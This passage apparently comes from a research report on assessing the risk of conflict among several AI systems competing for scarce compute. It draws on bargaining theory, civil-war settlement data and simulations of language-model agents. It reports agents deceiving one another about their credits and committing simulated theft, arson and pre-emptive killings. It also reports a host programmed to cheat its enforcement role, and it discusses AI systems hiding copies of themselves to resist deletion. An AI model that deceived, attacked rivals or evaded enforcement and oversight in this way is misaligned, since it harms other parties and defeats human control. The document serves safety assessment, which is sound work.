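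Realistic threat had about twice the effect of symbolic threat on hourly hostile actions, with coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16. The interaction between them was −0.15, so symbolic threat added almost nothing when the agents already faced a realistic one. Non-hostile contact between the groups was followed by less hostility.

Some features of the design limit what this says about violent conflict:

- The experimenters told the agents what to feel, so the results don't show that AI systems would come to feel threatened by themselves.
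- The hostile actions included verbal attacks and disrupting a meeting, which fall well short of simulated violence.
- Abdurahman and colleagues used Mistral models because models such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility.
- Arbitrary groups have few traditions to defend. Abdurahman and colleagues reply that this should weaken the response to realistic threats as well.

### Training runs, successors and survival

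AI systems may want things that seem impossible to share. Three plausible examples are sole control of a training run, the choice of a successor's goals, and the survival of a particular system. The table gives a judgement of how well four kinds of settlement would work for each.

| Stake | Taking turns | Side payments | Lottery | Joint successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole control of a training run | Poor if going first brings a lasting lead | Good if the winner pays in advance | Possible if the loser can't disrupt the run | Good. Both could design the model and keep a copy. |
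| A successor's goals | Poor. The successor may resist later changes. | Possible | Possible if both give up control before the draw | Good if they can specify the goals precisely |
| Survival of one system | Good if the system accepts being stored | Poor if it values only its own survival | Poor. The loser has little left to lose. | Good only if the system accepts the successor as a substitute |

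Computation is easy to divide. If speed depended only on the number of chips, a run that took three months on 100,000 chips would take five months on 60,000. A and B can't both be first, but they could run the training together and each keep a copy of the resulting model, which two governments couldn't do with a province. Sharing the model fails only if it is valuable because the other side doesn't have it.

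A joint successor, which Clifton calls a "value handshake", seems to suit a dispute about goals best. But it is easy to give the successor a bad treaty. Suppose A and B each value chips in proportion to how many they get, and they tell the successor to maximise 0.6 times A's benefit plus 0.4 times B's. Each chip would add 0.6 to the total if A got it and only 0.4 if B did, so the successor would give every chip to A, and B would rather fight than accept that.

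If the successor instead maximised the product of A's benefit to the power 0.6 and B's benefit to the power 0.4, it would give A 60,000 chips and B 40,000. The treaty could also fix those shares directly.

The handover is risky too, because A and B have to give up their means of fighting before the successor can safely take over. They could transfer their chips in matching batches so that neither gains an advantage during the process. But either could still keep a hidden copy of itself in case the other cheated.

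It may be possible to divide even survival, which looks like the most indivisible stake. A stored copy takes up very little hardware, so a neutral host could keep copies of both systems and run them in alternate months. If one system wants to survive only to pursue some other goal, a reliable promise to spend 35,000 chips on that goal might satisfy it even if it never ran again. A lottery works worst for this stake, because a system facing deletion has little reason to honour the result when no penalty can make it much worse off.

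An assessor could offer each of these settlements to the systems in a simulation, make the same offers to their owners, and note which ones they refuse. If Goddard is right, the owners' public statements also matter. A ministry that has told voters the chips are a national birthright may later be unable to accept a split, even if its AI system recommends one.

### Agents that lose less by fighting

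All these settlements depend on both sides counting destruction as a loss, which some agents might not do. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself.

The effect of spite on the bargaining range is easy to calculate. Let *s* be how much A values each chip that B goes without, compared with a chip of its own. The smallest share A will accept instead of fighting is then

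*p*(1 − *d*) + *ds*/(1 + *s*).

The first term is what an ordinary A would accept, and the second is the extra that a spiteful A demands. If both systems are equally spiteful, the bargaining range shrinks from *d* to *d*(1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*). The table uses *d* = 0.2 and also shows how large A and B's combined overconfidence about winning can be before a deal becomes impossible.

| Spite of each system (*s*) | Bargaining range | Combined overconfidence allowed |
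|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 25 points |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 20 points |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 15 points |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 8 points |
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |

Spite can be conditional. A vengeful agent wants to harm only those it thinks have wronged it, and other agents may be spiteful only towards a particular group. A vengeful agent could bargain normally for years, then become much harder to deal with after one incident, such as an accidental power cut that it mistook for an attack.

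Unforgiving agents can be harmless until they meet each other. If an unforgiving A insists on 0.60, an ordinary B will agree, because B can concede up to 0.68. But if B is also unforgiving and insists on 0.50, they fight. The result is the same as with incompatible commitments, although neither system chose to commit.

Risk-seeking systems may be unable to agree on a fixed division. Suppose each system values a share *x* of the chips at *x*², so that half the chips are worth only a quarter as much as all of them. Fighting gives A a 60% chance of getting 80% of the chips, which is worth 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.384, so A needs a guaranteed share of at least 0.62. B needs at least 0.51 by the same reasoning, and the two shares add up to more than 1. Powell's lottery solves this problem by giving A a 60% chance of getting all the chips and B a 40% chance. These chances are worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B,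 compared with 0.384 and 0.256 from fighting.

A lottery doesn't solve the problem of spite, because it still gives a hated rival a chance of winning everything. If both systems have *s* = 1, no lottery leaves both better off than fighting.

Agents can also attack each other without spite. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated a hunter-gatherer society in which language-model agents could hunt, share food, rob and fight. Each run began with eight agents, two each of four types. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, kin-focused agents cared about their families, reciprocal agents cared about those who cared about others in return, and universal agents cared about everyone. Zhou and colleagues did 20 runs, mainly with GPT-5-mini, in four settings.

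When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes killed other selfish agents. They reasoned that agents like themselves would never help or share, which made them dangerous competitors. Kin-focused agents also attacked selfish ones pre-emptively. Selfish agents survived to the end in only 4 of the 20 runs, and in 1 of the 4 with scarce food.

The killings were rare, though, and four runs are too few to estimate how often scarcity would lead to them. The selfishness did not develop by itself, because the prompts assigned each agent its type and another step checked that its plans fitted. The rules also favoured attackers, because a failed attack, unlike a failed hunt, did not trigger automatic retaliation. Still, the selfish agents had a reason to kill that didn't depend on enjoying a rival's loss. An assessor who finds no spite should still check what each system expects from rivals like itself.

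### How training could reward spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk's proposal describes several ways training might make an AI system spiteful. The simplest is to reward relative performance. Suppose two agents each have 10 points, and one can spend 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's. Attacking puts it ahead, 9 to 7. A developer who keeps whichever agent is ahead will keep the attacker, while one who looks only at each agent's own score will prefer an agent that kept its 10 points.

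This pressure should be greatest when there are few competitors. In a tournament of a hundred agents, one that gives up a point to hurt a single rival falls behind the other 98. Hammond and colleagues add that training agents to gain control of a limited resource could have a similar effect, because their objectives are then directly opposed.

It is less clear that such an agent would come to value harm for its own sake. It might learn to hurt rivals only when doing so raises its score, and would then stop once it was no longer being scored. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk think that habits from early training could become lasting goals, but they aren't confident that developers could predict or prevent this.

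Spite may also be useful in bargaining. Rivals will concede more to an agent if they believe it would accept losses to hurt them, so training would reward the agent for that reputation. A model might also learn spite from people. In the experiment in *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a third of people put a negative weight on another person's payoff. Among the rest, the typical person gave a stranger's payoff a positive weight, about one-ninth of the weight they gave their own. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks people rarely want to impose large losses on everyone, but spite over small sums could still be common.

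Finally, training may not correct a tendency that never appears during training. Suppose all the agents in a training game cooperate because each would punish a cheat forever. Since nobody cheats, the punishment is never carried out, and the developers never discover that it is far too harsh. Training on a narrow task can also have much wider effects than intended. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, found that narrow fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) produced behaviour that mirrored human antisocial behaviour.

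### Measuring spite in language models

The most direct test is whether a model gives up something to make another model worse off. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) ran this test on eight models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model chose among four ways of giving points to itself and a peer. It could change its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after seeing what the peer had supposedly chosen. The experiment used three sets of payoffs, with 896 conversations for each.

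We can estimate *s* from one set of payoffs. The last column below applies the earlier spite formula to the experiment's options.

| Option | Points for the model | Points for the peer | Best option if *s* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | −1 | −6 | above 0.75 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B. Llama 4 Maverick moved from moderate options to ones that heavily penalised its peer and lowered its own score. Mistral Small was the most consistently cooperative. With another set of payoffs, one Qwen model gave up four points to reduce its opponent's score after the opponent made an aggressive move.

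Choosing B may reflect competitiveness rather than spite, because the prompt described the game as a 100-point evaluation and B is also the best choice for a model that wants the highest score it can get while staying ahead. If the choice does reflect spite, it implies enough to use up a noticeable part of the bargaining range. The peer's moves were also invented, and nothing depended on the points. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the figures are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to current systems.

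Asking models about their feelings works even less well. Ramamoorthy and colleagues found that models mostly denied envy when asked directly but gave high ratings on a questionnaire about being outperformed. Gemini 2.0 Flash called a rival's superiority "infuriating". *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares people's ratings of motives with those of Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models. If models understate malice, as its title states, a low questionnaire score is weak evidence that a system isn't spiteful.

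Experiments on punishment come closer to measuring vengefulness. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a model watches someone divide 30 points with another person, and can then spend up to 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Emotion influenced the models' choices more than the number of points they would lose by punishing. A system that behaved this way in a real dispute might retaliate even when the damage to itself would outweigh any benefit.

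However, costly punishment isn't always revenge. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which players contribute to a shared fund and can then pay to punish each other. Punishment raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered the models' by 0.25 to 2.32. Some models punished the players who had contributed most. Being punished in one round was almost uncorrelated with punishing others in the next (−0.13 to 0.12), so the models were not retaliating. Their choice of targets also varied with model size and the wording of the instructions.

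An assessor should therefore repeat any test of spite with several wordings and remove any suggestion that the aim is to beat the other player. A model's internal activity could provide a second measure. Abdurahman and colleagues found an activity pattern linked to hostility in their model, and strengthening that pattern raised the average hostility of the model's responses from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. A rise in the pattern during a peaceful negotiation could be a warning, though nobody has shown that it predicts an attack.

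The assessor should also run the points game before and after a simulated attack on the system, because conditional spite may not appear in a test without an attack. If *s* rose from 0.1 to 0.5 in both A and B after an incident, their bargaining range would shrink from 0.16 to 0.07, even if their power and knowledge stayed the same.

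## Checking who would enforce an agreement

A and B can both do better than they would by fighting if they draw lots for the chips, take turns with them or build a joint successor. But under each arrangement, at some point one system has given something up and could lose the rest if the other cheats. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the deal has a third-party guarantor, meaning an outsider able and willing to punish whoever breaks it.

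### Why civil wars rarely end in a deal

Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, examined 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. Only eight, or about 20%, ended in a negotiated settlement that held for at least five years, while 55% of wars between states ended through negotiation. The civil war figure depends on the count. Walter puts it at 29% since 1940 in *Designing Transitions from Violent Civil War*.

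The two sides could often agree on terms. They held serious talks in 17 of the 41 wars, and *Designing Transitions from Civil War* (Walter 1999) lists 13 wars in which they reached a settlement. Five of those settlements collapsed. In China, for example, the Communists and Nationalists agreed on a coalition government and a single army, then went back to war.

Walter argues that disarmament makes civil wars harder to settle than wars between states. Two states that make peace can each keep an army, but the two sides in a civil war have to merge theirs. During the merger, neither side can defend itself, and no government yet exists to protect them. Disarming in small matching steps doesn't solve this, because at some point each side becomes too weak to resist, and a rival that means to cheat can wait until then. Monitors can't fully solve it either, because weapons are easy to hide. Robert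 Mugabe, who led rebels in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), said the rebels would rather let the white government have every seat in parliament than let it keep the army.

This is a commitment problem like the ones caused by growth in power, except that the agreement itself causes the shift. Suppose A would win a fight with probability 0.6, fighting would destroy a fifth of the chips, and the two agree on a 60–40 split. If B then dismantles its defences, A's chance of winning rises to 0.95. A could expect 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 of the original chips from attacking, compared with 0.60 from keeping its word. B can foresee this, so it keeps its defences and the deal fails.

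### What outside guarantees changed

Guarantees were the best predictor of success in Walter's data. The table covers the 17 wars in which the two sides negotiated.

| | Settlement held | War continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| No outside guarantee | 2 | 9 |

The six successes with a guarantee were Lebanon in 1958 and 1976, the Dominican Republic in 1965, Sudan in 1972, Zimbabwe in 1979 and Nicaragua in 1989. The two without a guarantee were Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. In both these wars, the parties had relied on fighters whose loyalty they could buy, so they had no separate armies to disband.

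Chance is an unlikely explanation. If guarantees made no difference, all six guaranteed deals would be among the eight successes in 17 talks only about once in 440 tries. Outsiders may have guaranteed only the agreements that were likely to hold, and this is harder to rule out. Walter looked for cases where the parties had settled their political differences but lacked protection. In Uganda in 1985, Britain and Canada declined to join a force to monitor the ceasefire, and nobody carried out the peace accord. In Chad in 1979, a promised African force didn't arrive on time, and the new joint government broke down within months. These cases are useful evidence that guarantees matter, though the outsiders may have stayed away because they expected the deals to fail.

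The coding also favours the theory. Walter counted a very large deployment as a guarantee if it brought peace, so the two cases of this kind, both in Lebanon, could not have counted against guarantees. Without them, guarantees succeeded in four cases out of four, which would still happen by chance only about once in 90 tries. Outsiders also made a promise in Chad, but it counts as a case without a guarantee because nobody kept the promise. The data therefore show that peace followed guarantees that outsiders honoured, which is weaker than showing that a promise is enough.

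Five years is also a weak standard. Historians usually date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990, and Sudan went back to war in 1983. Walter argues that outsiders can get the parties through disarmament, but that a lasting peace also needs political arrangements that both sides can accept.

### What made a guarantor believable

According to Walter, a guarantor is credible only if it has its own reason to care about the agreement, enough force to punish either side, and a visible way to show that it will act. Britain, for example, had old colonial ties to Zimbabwe and stationed British and other Commonwealth troops where the rebels assembled. Mugabe later called the troops' presence "really vital" because it stopped government forces from attacking those places.

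The guarantor didn't have to be neutral. White Rhodesians thought Britain favoured them, and Walter suggests that this made them more confident of surviving as a minority. A somewhat biased guarantor may therefore help if it leans towards the side with more to fear.

Guarantees also varied in strength. Sudan's guarantee was little more than a personal promise from the Ethiopian emperor, but the treaty gave the south its own regional government and half the places in the army's southern command. In Lebanon, the treaties settled much less about who would hold power, and outsiders sent many thousands of troops. Walter concludes that a weaker outside guarantee can be enough when the agreement leaves each side with some strength of its own.

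This matters for AI systems because, unlike the two sides in a civil war, they may not have to disarm. A and B could divide the 100,000 chips and each keep its own data centre, security staff and backups, much as states keep their armies. They would face the same danger as the sides in a civil war if they agreed to move onto shared hardware or hand everything to a joint successor. An arrangement that looks fairer or more efficient may therefore need a much stronger enforcer.

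In Walter's results, settlements ended two of the ten wars in which the country would have been easy to divide (20%) and four of the 23 in which division looked impossible (17%). Being able to divide the stakes doesn't seem to have helped much when nobody could protect the parties afterwards.

### Peacekeepers go to the harder cases

Studies of peacekeeping have more cases, but peacekeepers do not go to countries at random. Suppose they go only to difficult countries, where they cut the risk of another war from 60% to 40%, while easier countries have a 30% risk without them. A simple comparison would find war recurring more often where there were peacekeepers, even though they had prevented a third of the wars that would otherwise have occurred there.

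Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, dealt with this by first examining where missions went, then controlling for conditions that also affect how hard peace is to keep. She found that peacekeepers tended to go to harder cases and that, with these controls, peace lasted longer where they were present. Gilligan and Sergenti (2008), in *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?*, matched cases that had a United Nations mission with similar ones that didn't. They found that missions helped peace last after a war but had no clear effect on ending ongoing wars.

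*Beyond Keeping Peace* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon 2014) studied UN missions during African civil wars and found that larger numbers of armed troops were associated with fewer battle deaths, while larger numbers of police or unarmed observers were not. This fits Walter's view that a guarantor must be prepared to use force. But *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (Fortna 2008) found that after wars, missions based on the parties' consent kept the peace about as well as missions with a mandate to use force. Besides using force, peacekeepers can reassure each side, settle small incidents and make cheating easier to see.

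*The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (Walter, Howard and Fortna, 2021) reviews this research and finds a strong, consistent link between peacekeeping and less violence. The remaining weakness is that researchers can control only for what they can measure. If diplomats can tell which leaders sincerely want peace and send missions to their countries, the studies will overestimate how much peacekeeping reduces violence.

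An enforcer for AI agreements could also look more effective than it is. A cloud company that agreed to police only friendly customers might never see a breach. Experiments with AI agents avoid this problem, because the experimenter decides which groups get an enforcer.

### Ten agents with rules and no enforcement

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten AI agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking, trading and voting. They needed energy to stay alive and credits to buy it. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. They could file complaints and vote to punish each other, yet nobody enforced the rules and no crime led to a punishment.

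Five worlds had the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four used a single AI model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Simulated crime | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | Very active, with 58 proposals |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all lost within four days | Extreme violence and arson | Few proposals |
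| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Kept rising throughout | Moderately active |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 crimes, rising fast and then levelling off | Active but divided |

In a follow-up study, *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) examined the logs and concluded that the ten Grok agents seemed to have died from running out of energy, not from crimes. Theft and arson may have made survival harder, but the peaceful GPT-5-mini world died out too. The number of survivors is therefore a poor measure of simulated violence.

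The Claude world shows that agents can respect rules against violence without enforcement, but its agents weren't always honest. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases of deception in that world. In almost all of them, an agent that still had credits to spend claimed to have none and asked others for some.

Behaviour also depended on the other agents. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own world but 0.4% in the mixed one. A Claude agent called Kade committed no crimes among other Claude agents. In the mixed world, a Gemini agent burned down Kade's home twice. Kade had no effective way to complain, and responded with a threat and two thefts.

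The published figures come from one run of each world. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each setup several times and the general outcome was consistent, but the numbers varied and they make no statistical claims. The prompts also encouraged conflict. Agents needed a score called Influence, which they could raise by punching or intimidating others, and the prompt for one role, Anchor, included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". The models were cheaper versions, chosen to limit the cost of a long simulation, so the results are weak evidence about which company's strongest systems would behave best.

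### Refusing, punishing and recording

Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt a smaller version of this world to test enforcement. They ran 79 simulations in four studies and registered their hypotheses before each study. Every agent used Grok 4.20 because Grok had been the most violent model in the original. Each run lasted two or three simulated days, and each condition had three to five runs.

Their enforcement system, CoordX, records every action as a signed entry that the parties can check. It can also block an action before it takes effect. Two of the three researchers designed its record-keeping protocol and all three designed the rules system that blocks actions, so they had a stake in the result. They registered the studies in advance and published every run, which helps, but other teams still need to repeat the work.

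The first study tested records and refusals separately. Keeping signed records of every action, without enforcing anything, made no clear difference. Refusing all four types of simulated crime reduced those crimes to zero, as expected from the design, but one of the three towns with refusals still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy.

The second and third studies compared refusals with punishment. In some runs, witnesses' reports had a realistic chance of being upheld, while in others the signed record could prove any reported crime. Agents in the second study had to go to a police station to report a crime, and few did. In the third, they could report from anywhere. The table totals five runs per condition and shows Anchor separately from the other nine agents.

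| Condition | Simulated crimes by Anchor | By the other nine | Reports proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Second study, three days* | | | |
| No enforcement | 152 | 39 | 0 of 3 |
| Punishment, witnesses | 249 | 18 | 17 of 43 |
| Punishment, signed record | 251 | 9 | 11 of 11 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |
| *Third study, two days* | | | |
| Punishment, witnesses | 126 | 28 | 21 of 50 |
| Punishment, signed record | 107 | 11 | 36 of 39 |

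Punishment hardly seemed to affect Anchor. Across both conditions in the third study, it received 54 of the 57 punishments, and the median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or one turn. Offenders also attacked agents that had reported them, 32 times in that study alone.

Anchor was still instructed to create conflict, including through physical confrontation, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. The experiment therefore shows that punishment did little to change an agent prompted to seek trouble, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent that attacks only when it expects to gain.

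The other nine may have been easier to deter. They committed fewer simulated crimes when punishment was possible, and fewer still when proof was certain. This happened in the second study even though the signed record led to only 11 punishments in five runs. The prompts told agents how enforcement worked, and that warning may have mattered more than the punishments. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it. Some of the difference could also be chance, because there were so few runs and the number of crimes in a single run ranged from 2 to 123.

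### When punishment is large enough

The punishments may have been too weak. By Hyland-Wood and colleagues' rough calculation, an act of intimidation gained an agent 80 points of Influence, and a proven report took away 210. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses, both less than the gain. For the expected penalty to exceed the gain, agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes with the signed record, or about 78% with witnesses.

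The same calculation applies to the agreement over the chips, where A gains 0.76 − 0.60 = 0.16 by attacking once B has disarmed. If an enforcer would notice half of such attacks and punish half of those it noticed, the penalty would have to be worth at least 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, or 64,000 chips. Threatening to take away the 60,000 chips A was due under the agreement would not be enough, although A might also have other hardware to lose.

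Other experiments that Hyland-Wood and colleagues review give mixed results on punishment. In *Law in Silico*, agents chose crime less often in single decisions when they believed the punishment was more severe. In a simulated market of 18 agents, however, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints. These results suggest that deterrence can work on some AI agents but that an assessor should test it on the systems involved.

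### What a guarantee adds

Prevention makes an attack fail whatever the attacker wants. Deterrence leaves the attack possible but threatens a penalty meant to make it not worthwhile, so it depends on the attacker noticing and caring about the penalty. A guarantee is a promise to protect the parties while they carry out an agreement, and the guarantor may keep it by preventing attacks, punishing them, or both. For example, British and other Commonwealth troops in Zimbabwe stood between the two armies, and attacking them would have brought Britain into the fight.

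The potential victim also has to find the guarantee convincing. Suppose the threat of punishment would deter A 95% of the time. B could still refuse to disarm if it would be permanently deleted in the other 5%, even if an outsider thought the odds were good. Since punishing A afterwards wouldn't bring B back, a protected backup that let B survive if the enforcer failed might reassure it more than a larger penalty would.

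Prevention seems the best choice for actions that nobody should ever take, and the CoordX experiments support it within the simulation. Prevention worked there because every simulated crime was a tool call that had to pass through the shared system. The agents had no way to attack that system, so the experiments didn't test its security.

In a real conflict, A and B would have ways to harm each other outside the system that enforces their agreement. If they share the software that controls a data centre's cooling, that software can block an order to shut the cooling down. But it can't stop a drone that one owner launches from its own land, or prevent A from sending B's staff a message that breaks no formal rule but persuades them to make a disastrous mistake. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite security incidents in 2026 in which AI agents interacted through channels that nobody had approved,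 so an assessor can't assume that all contact will go through the intended system.

Blocking one type of attack may also lead agents to switch to another type instead of attacking less. In one CoordX run with limits on each crime, the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and then moved on to punching. Many actions are harder to classify than intimidation or punching. Deleting a server's files might be routine maintenance or an attack on a rival, and a rule that forbids it would stop both. The CoordX rules avoided this problem because the four tools they banned, out of 39, had no purpose except crime.

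### Who enforces against the enforcer

The fourth CoordX study divided the ten agents among three organisations. In one version, a single organisation hosted the whole platform, checked the actions and judged the complaints. When that host was honest, no simulated crimes occurred in five runs, so the other organisations didn't need a more elaborate system.

When the host cheated, it let through 71 crimes, all committed by Anchor, which belonged to the host organisation. Thirty-nine of the victims were on Anchor's own side. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints that agents made, but it upheld all 55 false accusations that it had arranged against agents from the other organisations. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had programmed the host to cheat, so the study shows how much harm a cheating host could do to the others, not whether AI systems or companies would choose to cheat.

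Agents in the other two organisations made more complaints on the second day than on the first, although no complaint had succeeded, and nobody proposed removing an agent that belonged to the cheating organisation. An assessor shouldn't assume that AI systems will notice a corrupt enforcer and replace it, at least not within two simulated days.

In the alternative version, an action took effect only after every other organisation had approved it, and no organisation could judge complaints against itself. The same cheating then produced no crimes and no false convictions. Because the checks were spread among the parties, they didn't need to trust a single host.

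This solution has weaknesses that the study didn't test. If every organisation must approve each action, any one of them might paralyse a rival by refusing to approve its harmless actions. Two might also work together against the third. Even the shared checks relied on the simulation's software to carry out the parties' decisions faithfully, whereas in a data centre, whoever controls the machines could make them ignore a decision.

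Limits on the enforcer's power may help. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a model share a pool of money over 12 rounds. Whatever they left doubled, up to $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. In some games one agent was a "boss", who chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, but could take no more than anyone else. In others it was a "king", who also chose last but could take everything left.

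GPT-5 agents kept the pool going in all five runs when they were equal and in all five with a boss, but the pool collapsed in every run with a king. Although GPT-4o agents kept it going in all five runs even with a king, most of the models did much worse once one agent had more power. The boss and king had no duty to enforce anything, so the results are evidence about unchecked power rather than about enforcers. Still, they are a reason to let an enforcer block an attack but not take the chips.

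An enforcer strong enough to defeat all four systems in the example could also take over. If it were an AI system, the population would no longer be multipolar. An outsider that controls only a specific resource, such as the power supply or future chip deliveries, might be able to punish a breach without being able to take over.

### Questions for a proposed enforcer

The assessor should put the same questions to a company, government or shared system that offers to enforce an agreement.

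| | What to ask | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Which attacks can it stop, which can it only punish, and which would it never see? | A list of every route each system has to its rivals' hardware, staff and backups |
| Speed | Can it act before an attack does permanent damage? | The time it needs to detect, decide and respond in an unannounced drill |
| Independence | Does it own, fund or depend on one of the parties, and who can overrule it? | Contracts, control of the records, and whether the other parties can check its decisions |
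| Willingness | What would it lose by acting, and what would it lose by doing nothing? | Past decisions, powers approved in advance, and money it forfeits if it fails to act |

A fast response matters more for AI systems than it did in most civil wars. If A could delete B's copies in ten minutes, an automatic system that responded in two could prevent it, while a committee that met the next morning could only punish A. Walter recommends that guarantors get approval in advance from their own governments, and an AI enforcer would also need advance approval for its first response. But a fast automatic response could punish the wrong system, so it would be safer to begin with a reversible step, such as cutting a connection.

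The assessor should check whether the enforcer would be willing to punish even the party that is hardest to punish. Suppose the company that hosts the four systems can disconnect any of them within seconds. Its reach and speed seem sufficient to stop attacks through its own network. But if A's owner provides half the company's income, the company may hesitate to disconnect A, and B will know this. The company's promise to enforce the agreement might be more believable if it had to pay B a large sum for failing to act.

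The government ministry could offer to enforce the agreement instead. It has legal powers over the companies and can send police to a data centre, but it also owns one of the competing systems. The other parties might accept the ministry as enforcer if a court could overrule it and they could inspect its records. Even then, they would need another enforcer for disputes with the ministry.

The system whose start-up closed is the hardest to protect. It has no owner to complain on its behalf or pay for a guarantor, and an enforcer may not accept that it has any right to the chips. If the others agree on a division and leave it out, their guarantee gives it no reason to stop hiding copies or preparing to defend itself.

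## Counting the parties and looking for clashing commitments

The checks so far mostly treat conflict as two-sided, but four systems want the 100,000 chips. With more systems, more of them might attack first, and it is harder to satisfy all their demands at once.

### Simulated war with two agents and with three

Chupilkin tested the effect of the number of agents with a simple game. In each round, every agent chose to attack or do nothing. The game ended as soon as anyone attacked, or after ten rounds, a limit the agents didn't know about. The prompt ranked the outcomes for each agent without giving numerical payoffs. From best to worst, they were attacking while the other did nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked.

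GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Sonnet each played 20 games of each of four versions, for a total of 320 games. One version was the basic two-agent game. The other three each made one change to it, which was adding a third agent, telling the agents that there would be exactly ten rounds, or letting them send public messages. The table shows how many games ended in simulated war.

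| Model | Two agents | Three agents | Known last round | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Knowing which round would be last had the largest effect. In the tenth round, an agent has no future cooperation to lose, so it attacks. If both agents expect that, they have no reason to hold back in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Agents often wrote out this argument in their private notes, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first round. Even Sonnet, which never fought in the basic game, fought every time. An assessor should therefore look for end dates that all the systems know about, such as a planned shutdown or the expiry of a shared hosting contract.

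The result for messages is harder to interpret. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second round on, but 33 of the 34 wars in the version with messages began in the first round, compared with 51 of the 52 wars in the version without. The whole improvement therefore came before anyone had read a message. Expecting to talk seems to have made the agents more patient, or perhaps the mention of messages in the prompt was enough. The experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the talking itself helped.

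### How much of the increase is arithmetic

Adding a third agent raises the risk of war even if no agent behaves differently, because one attack is enough to start a war. Two agents stay at peace in 35% of games. If each agent independently has the same chance of never attacking, that chance must be √0.35, or about 0.59. Three such agents would stay at peace in 0.59³, or about 21%, of games and go to war in 79%. The observed figure was 81.3%, so adding the third agent seems to have hardly changed how each agent behaved.

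But this calculation treats four very different models as one. Calculated separately for each model, unchanged behaviour would produce war in 99% of three-agent games for GPT-5, 97% for Gemini, 88% for GPT-5 Mini and none for Sonnet. The average is 71%, about 10 points below the actual rate. By this better comparison, adding a third agent without any change in behaviour accounts for about 6 points of the 16-point increase, and the rest came from agents becoming more willing to attack. The share of agents that attacked also rose, from 49% in the two-agent games (79 of 160) to 62% in the three-agent games (149 of 240).

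Most of the unexplained increase comes from Sonnet, which fought in none of its 20 two-agent games and six of its 20 three-agent games. If its agents were equally likely to attack in both versions, a difference this large would occur at most about once in 100 tries. The other models already fought so often in two-agent games that their rate of fighting could hardly rise. These results are evidence that a third agent changes behaviour, but that evidence depends heavily on the six Sonnet games.

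The change makes sense because holding back is riskier against two agents than against one. If each of the other agents has a 40% chance of attacking, the chance of being attacked rises from 40% with one to 64% with two. The share of the agents' private notes containing precautionary or pre-emptive arguments also rose, from 28% to 34%.

### What a one-word attack can show

The agents in this game had no chips to divide, no way to make an offer and no weapons. With three agents, an attacker didn't choose a target. "Attack" was a word with a place in a ranking, and the ranking would be the same whether war destroyed 1% or 99% of the prize. In the bargaining model, that difference determines how much room there is for a deal.

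The prompt also didn't specify whether agents earned something in every round or only at the end. Attacking is better whatever the other agent does if only the final outcome counts, but waiting makes sense if agents earn something in every peaceful round. GPT-5's notes often assumed that only the final outcome counted, while Sonnet wrote about the risk of losing "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes". Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from how they read the prompt rather than how aggressive they are.

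Chupilkin presents the work mainly as a method for studying conflict and doesn't claim that it predicts how states would behave. More agents and a known ending both made simulated war more common, and the directions of these effects are useful. But the 65% figure would be a poor estimate of how often AI systems would fight over real hardware, especially since each model appears to have played only copies of itself.

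### When two demands add up to more than the prize

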